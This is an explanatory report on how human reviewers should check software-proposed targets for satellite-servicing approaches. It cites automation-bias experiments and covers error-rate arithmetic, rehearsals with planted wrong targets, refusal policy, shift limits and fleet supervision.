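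The software diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who used it, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked without it identified the fault correctly. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis ranged from 36% to 50% across the three versions of the software, a difference too small to mean much in groups of 14. Leaving students more of the repair work therefore didn't measurably protect them from a wrong diagnosis.

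Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to tell that the software was wrong. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had followed a wrong diagnosis, six hadn't opened all the necessary readings, four had opened them but couldn't correctly report what they had seen, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the software. A log showing that a reviewer opened every picture is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer registered what the pictures showed.

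People may rely too heavily on software even when they distrust it. Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with software that announced events and recommended responses. These students thought the software was less reliable than it was, and they knew that their gauges were always accurate. Even so, they followed an average of 3.92 of the six software instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the software failed to announce, compared with 0.18 among students who never had the software.

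In both experiments, people did better with the software when it was right, so neither supports removing it. In the cabin simulation, they diagnosed nearly 100% of ordinary faults correctly with its help and about 91% without it.

Flight controllers have more experience than students, but experience may not prevent automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found the bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Both findings could be true if training reduces the bias without eliminating it.

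Most of this evidence comes from aviation or from laboratory sessions lasting a few hours, while a flight team may use the same software for years, so operators shouldn't copy the percentages into a safety case. Research closer to the job covers other questions. *Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness in Manual and Automation-Aided Rendezvous and Docking* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2019) studied how automation affects docking by 15 novices and 12 experts, but not how well people check an identification.

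### What space operators want from the software

MACHINA, a US Space Force prototype, schedules observations for a worldwide network of telescopes. In *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024) asked what its future users would need in order to trust it. They report interviewing eight people, but their participant table lists seven. The hour-long interviews covered difficult decisions from the operators' own work and the help they wanted from software.

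The researchers drew 22 requirements from the answers and published a selection. Operators wanted to know the reasons behind a schedule, when a telescope last observed an object, and how the object had manoeuvred before. They would not let MACHINA set priorities, because people may have information the software lacks, such as news of political events or new orders. One said that the existing system "would be fooled if two objects changed places during an observation gap", which would be a form of cross-tagging. Some operators also drew a display with a timeline. The researchers' version showed successful observations in green and missed ones in red.

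The study didn't measure errors, so it can't show whether these features would help operators catch a wrong identification. Features that increase trust could make review worse. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) warns that overtrust leads people to rely on automation where it isn't suitable. A good display would make reviewers trust the software less when it is less likely to be right.

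*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for a person on the loop. In this US Air Force Research Laboratory programme, a neural network flies the satellite, and a separate safety filter changes any command that would break a limit, such as a minimum distance from another spacecraft. The prototype interface shows several possible trajectories, and the operator picks one or substitutes a manual plan. The operator can also rank the safety limits, change their values and turn them on or off. A timeline shows when the filter intervened and why. If the result is still unacceptable, the operator can override the software with scripted commands.

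The report leaves detailed analysis of the interface's effectiveness to future work. Until someone tests it with operators, a licensing authority can treat it as a promising design but not as evidence that this kind of supervision works. The displays cover motion, power and similar limits, so they could help an operator notice that a servicer is too close to an object, but not that the servicer has approached the wrong object.

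### How much error a reviewer removes

If software proposes a wrong target in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches 90% of those, wrong approvals fall to 0.2% of all proposals. If the reviewer catches only 30%, 1.4% remain. The general formula is

*wrong approvals = software's error rate × (1 − reviewer's catch rate)*.

Reviewers also refuse some correct targets. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls this disuse of automated advice, and calls accepting incorrect advice misuse. The table shows what hypothetical reviewers would do with 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong. In the last column, each approach to a correct target adds *B*, each approach to a wrong one subtracts 100*B*, and each refusal counts as zero.

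| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Right targets refused | Share of approvals that are wrong | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 20 | 0 | 2.0% | −1,020*B* |
| Catches 30%, refuses 1% of right targets | 14 | 10 | 1.4% | −430*B* |
| Catches 90%, refuses 10% of right targets | 2 | 98 | 0.23% | 682*B* |
| Catches 90%, refuses 2% of right targets | 2 | 20 | 0.21% | 760*B* |
| Refuses 90% of all proposals at random | 2 | 882 | 2.0% | −102*B* |

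The random reviewer looks at no evidence, yet catches as many wrong targets as the two careful reviewers. An operator who reports a catch rate should therefore also report how often the reviewer refuses correct targets. A refusal, like an abstention by software, may only delay the approach, so the table may overstate the harm from refusals.

If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors still misses too many to meet the 0.1% limit for a close inspection in the earlier example. The reviewer would have to catch just over 95%.

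### Measuring the catch rate where the software is wrong

Overall accuracy is as misleading for reviewers as it is for classifiers. A person who approves all of the same 1,000 proposals is right 98% of the time. A reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong targets and refuses 2% of the right ones is right 97.8% of the time, so appears slightly worse.

The catch rate has to be measured on cases where the software is wrong, and these should resemble the mistakes it makes in practice, such as confusing the target with a sister satellite of the same design. For a similar reason, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of decisions about avoiding ships, made its software err more often on harder problems. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of the rocket stages that the software mistakes for the target, but only 30% of the sister satellites. If 18 of 20 wrong proposals are sister satellites and the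 other two are rocket stages, the reviewer catches about 37% overall.

Wrong proposals accumulate very slowly in real missions. At a 2% error rate, an operator would need about 1,000 proposals to collect 20 wrong ones. If the reviewer caught 18 of those 20, the true catch rate could still plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

Operators need to test reviewers with planted mistakes, but people behave differently when mistakes are common. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they worked by hand. A test in which a quarter of the targets are wrong will probably overstate how well the reviewer would do in service. Making only one target in 20 wrong is more realistic but takes longer. To include 60 wrong targets, the operator would need 1,200 reviews, or 300 hours at 15 minutes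 each.

### What to show the reviewer, and when

One reviewer should identify the object before seeing the software's answer. In the cabin experiment, 93% of the students without software diagnosed the critical fault correctly, compared with 57% of those who had seen the software's wrong diagnosis. This supports the idea only indirectly, because the students without software never saw its answer, whereas the reviewer would see it later.

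Reviewers who judge a target before seeing the software's answer make more mistakes on ordinary cases than reviewers who have its help. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and a reviewer working blind rejects 9% of the right targets and accepts 7% of the wrong ones, which are roughly the unaided students' error rates with faults. The reviewer would disagree with the software about 107 times, and the software would be wrong in about 19 of those cases. A disagreement should therefore lead to more checking, not an automatic refusal. A company that makes a few dozen approaches a year could easily do the extra checking.

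After recording a first judgement, the reviewer should see the software's answer beside the most plausible alternative, such as a sister satellite in a neighbouring orbit. The display should highlight the measurements that would distinguish the two. Having something specific to check may make the reviewer less likely to look at an error without noticing it. In the cabin experiment, students who noticed the mistake spent longer on each reading than those who missed it, but this doesn't prove that showing an alternative would make people look more carefully. A convincing alternative could also lead reviewers to reject more correct targets, so rehearsals should measure both missed errors and wrongly rejected targets.

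Besides the image evidence listed earlier, reviewers need the raw measurements and the age of each one. Operators in the study by Fitzgerald and colleagues asked for past observations and the reasons behind the software's choices, which partly supports this. The cabin experiments show the limits of providing measurements, since many students had the right readings open and still missed the contradiction. The main drawback is the time reviewers need to read the measurements, so the display should first show the few that distinguish between the candidates and keep the rest easy to open.

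### Rehearsing with wrong targets

Seeing the software fail once seems to help more than being warned that it might. In the second cabin experiment, the software gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it gave a wrong diagnosis later, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The students who saw the early failure also checked more of the necessary readings throughout the session, even as their trust in the software recovered.

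If the software proposed wrong targets 2% of the time and reviewers caught them at the same rates, reviewers without that experience would wrongly approve 0.41% of all proposals, and reviewers with it would wrongly approve 0.09%. The 0.09% figure would just meet the limit for close inspection, but it is based on only 44 people. Their true miss rate could plausibly have been as high as 14%, which would raise wrong approvals to 0.28% of proposals.

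Training must include failures like the ones the operator fears. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a similar simulation. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might happen. Experiencing missed alarms reduced later omission errors but didn't stop people from accepting wrong diagnoses. A servicing team should therefore rehearse both missed alarms and confident wrong identifications, including those involving sister satellites and swapped catalogue entries.

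Skilled people need time to prepare realistic rehearsal cases, and reviewers may recognise a case they have seen before. The rehearsal system should use the same screens as the real one but be unable to send commands to a servicer. After each rehearsal, reviewers should learn which targets were wrong and which measurements they could have used to spot the errors.

### Making refusal possible

A reviewer who expects to be penalised for refusing will need stronger evidence to refuse than to approve. *Human Factors for Space Operators* (Stilwell, Quakenbush et al., 2025) argues from aviation's experience that reporting works only if an organisation doesn't punish people for mistakes or for reporting them. It also notes that studies often find that economic pressure influences safety decisions. On a servicing mission, that pressure could come from a customer's deadline, a shrinking fuel reserve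 or a bonus for capture.

Making reviewers formally accountable, for instance by requiring a signature, may not be enough to keep them attentive, so operators should be wary of relying on it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried formal accountability with pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

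A refusal also needs to leave the spacecraft in a safe state, as when ClearSpace-1 returns to its 150-metre hold. Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. One described giving people an abort option that could increase the risk if they used it at the wrong time.

The operator should record every refusal, the reason for it and what later evidence showed. It should also check the work of any reviewer who has approved 400 proposals without a refusal, because if the software is wrong 2% of the time, the chance that all 400 were right is about 0.03%. Keeping these records takes little time, but managers could misuse them by rewarding a low refusal rate or setting a quota, so people other than the mission's managers should examine them. A mistaken refusal shouldn't count against the reviewer if the evidence at the time supported it.

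### Limiting cases per shift

Long periods of checking tire people, even when little happens. Stilwell and colleagues report that radar operators in the Second World War became less likely to detect signals the longer they kept watch, and that monotonous or partly automated work causes more mental fatigue than intense work. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* likewise describes how people get worse over time at picking out rare, unpredictable signals. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says people are least likely to catch software errors when the system is usually reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

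None of this establishes how many satellite reviews a person can safely do. An operator could start with a limit of four full identity reviews per shift, compare catch rates for early and late cases in rehearsals, and adjust the limit accordingly. A lower limit requires more staff. Where the orbit allows, the operator can also time the wait before a decision so that reviewers don't work between about 3 and 5 a.m., one of the daily low points in alertness that Stilwell and colleagues describe.

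### Whether a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer can miss the same mistake as the first. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions from automation and to miss events it failed to report. Both members of each crew worked with the same automated system, as two reviewers sharing a screen would.

Suppose software proposes the wrong target 2% of the time, and two reviewers each catch 70% of those errors. Either reviewer can stop the approach. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 9% of the wrong targets, so 0.18% of all proposals are wrong but still approved. If they miss exactly the same cases, that figure is 0.6%, the same as with one reviewer. Adding a second reviewer also means more correct targets are refused. If each reviewer independently refuses 2% of them, together they refuse nearly 4%.

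Giving the two reviewers different evidence should reduce the mistakes they share. One could examine the onboard pictures while the other checks the orbit history and the owner's records. Neither would see the software's answer or the other's judgement at first. They should then compare their reasons, since each may have missed something the other can explain. This takes twice as many reviewers, and no experiment described here tested it. An operator should therefore compare it with a single reviewer in rehearsals before relying on it. A second reviewer who only countersigns the first's decision probably adds little.

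### When one team supervises many servicers

Hobbs and colleagues want a few people to supervise a larger number of spacecraft. The earlier staffing estimate showed that few people are needed if they approve only the main steps, but it didn't account for requests that arrive at the same time.

Suppose one team supervises 20 servicers, again with five approvals each over seven weeks and three hours per approval. The team would handle about two approvals a day, or six hours of work, which would fit into one shift if the requests arrived at convenient times. If they arrive at random, the chance that another request will come in during any given review is more than one in five. With 100 servicers, the approvals would take about 31 hours a day, so the company would need at least four teams, and more to cover absences and busy days.

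Servicers should queue at safe hold points while they wait for approval. If they could proceed without an answer, they would do so unapproved whenever reviewers were too busy to respond. The company should also limit how many servicers can be in close approach at once, even if that leaves some of them idle.

When people supervise a fleet through alarms, the software determines which spacecraft they look at. The students in Skitka's experiment missed many events that their software didn't announce. The 2010 review also found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. People reviewing an object's identity should therefore not have to watch other servicers at the same time, and someone else should regularly inspect spacecraft that have raised no alarm.

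Servicers in one fleet are likely to run the same software. If a reviewer finds that the software has confused two satellites of the same design, the operator should hold every other servicer whose approval relied on the same method until people have rechecked its target.
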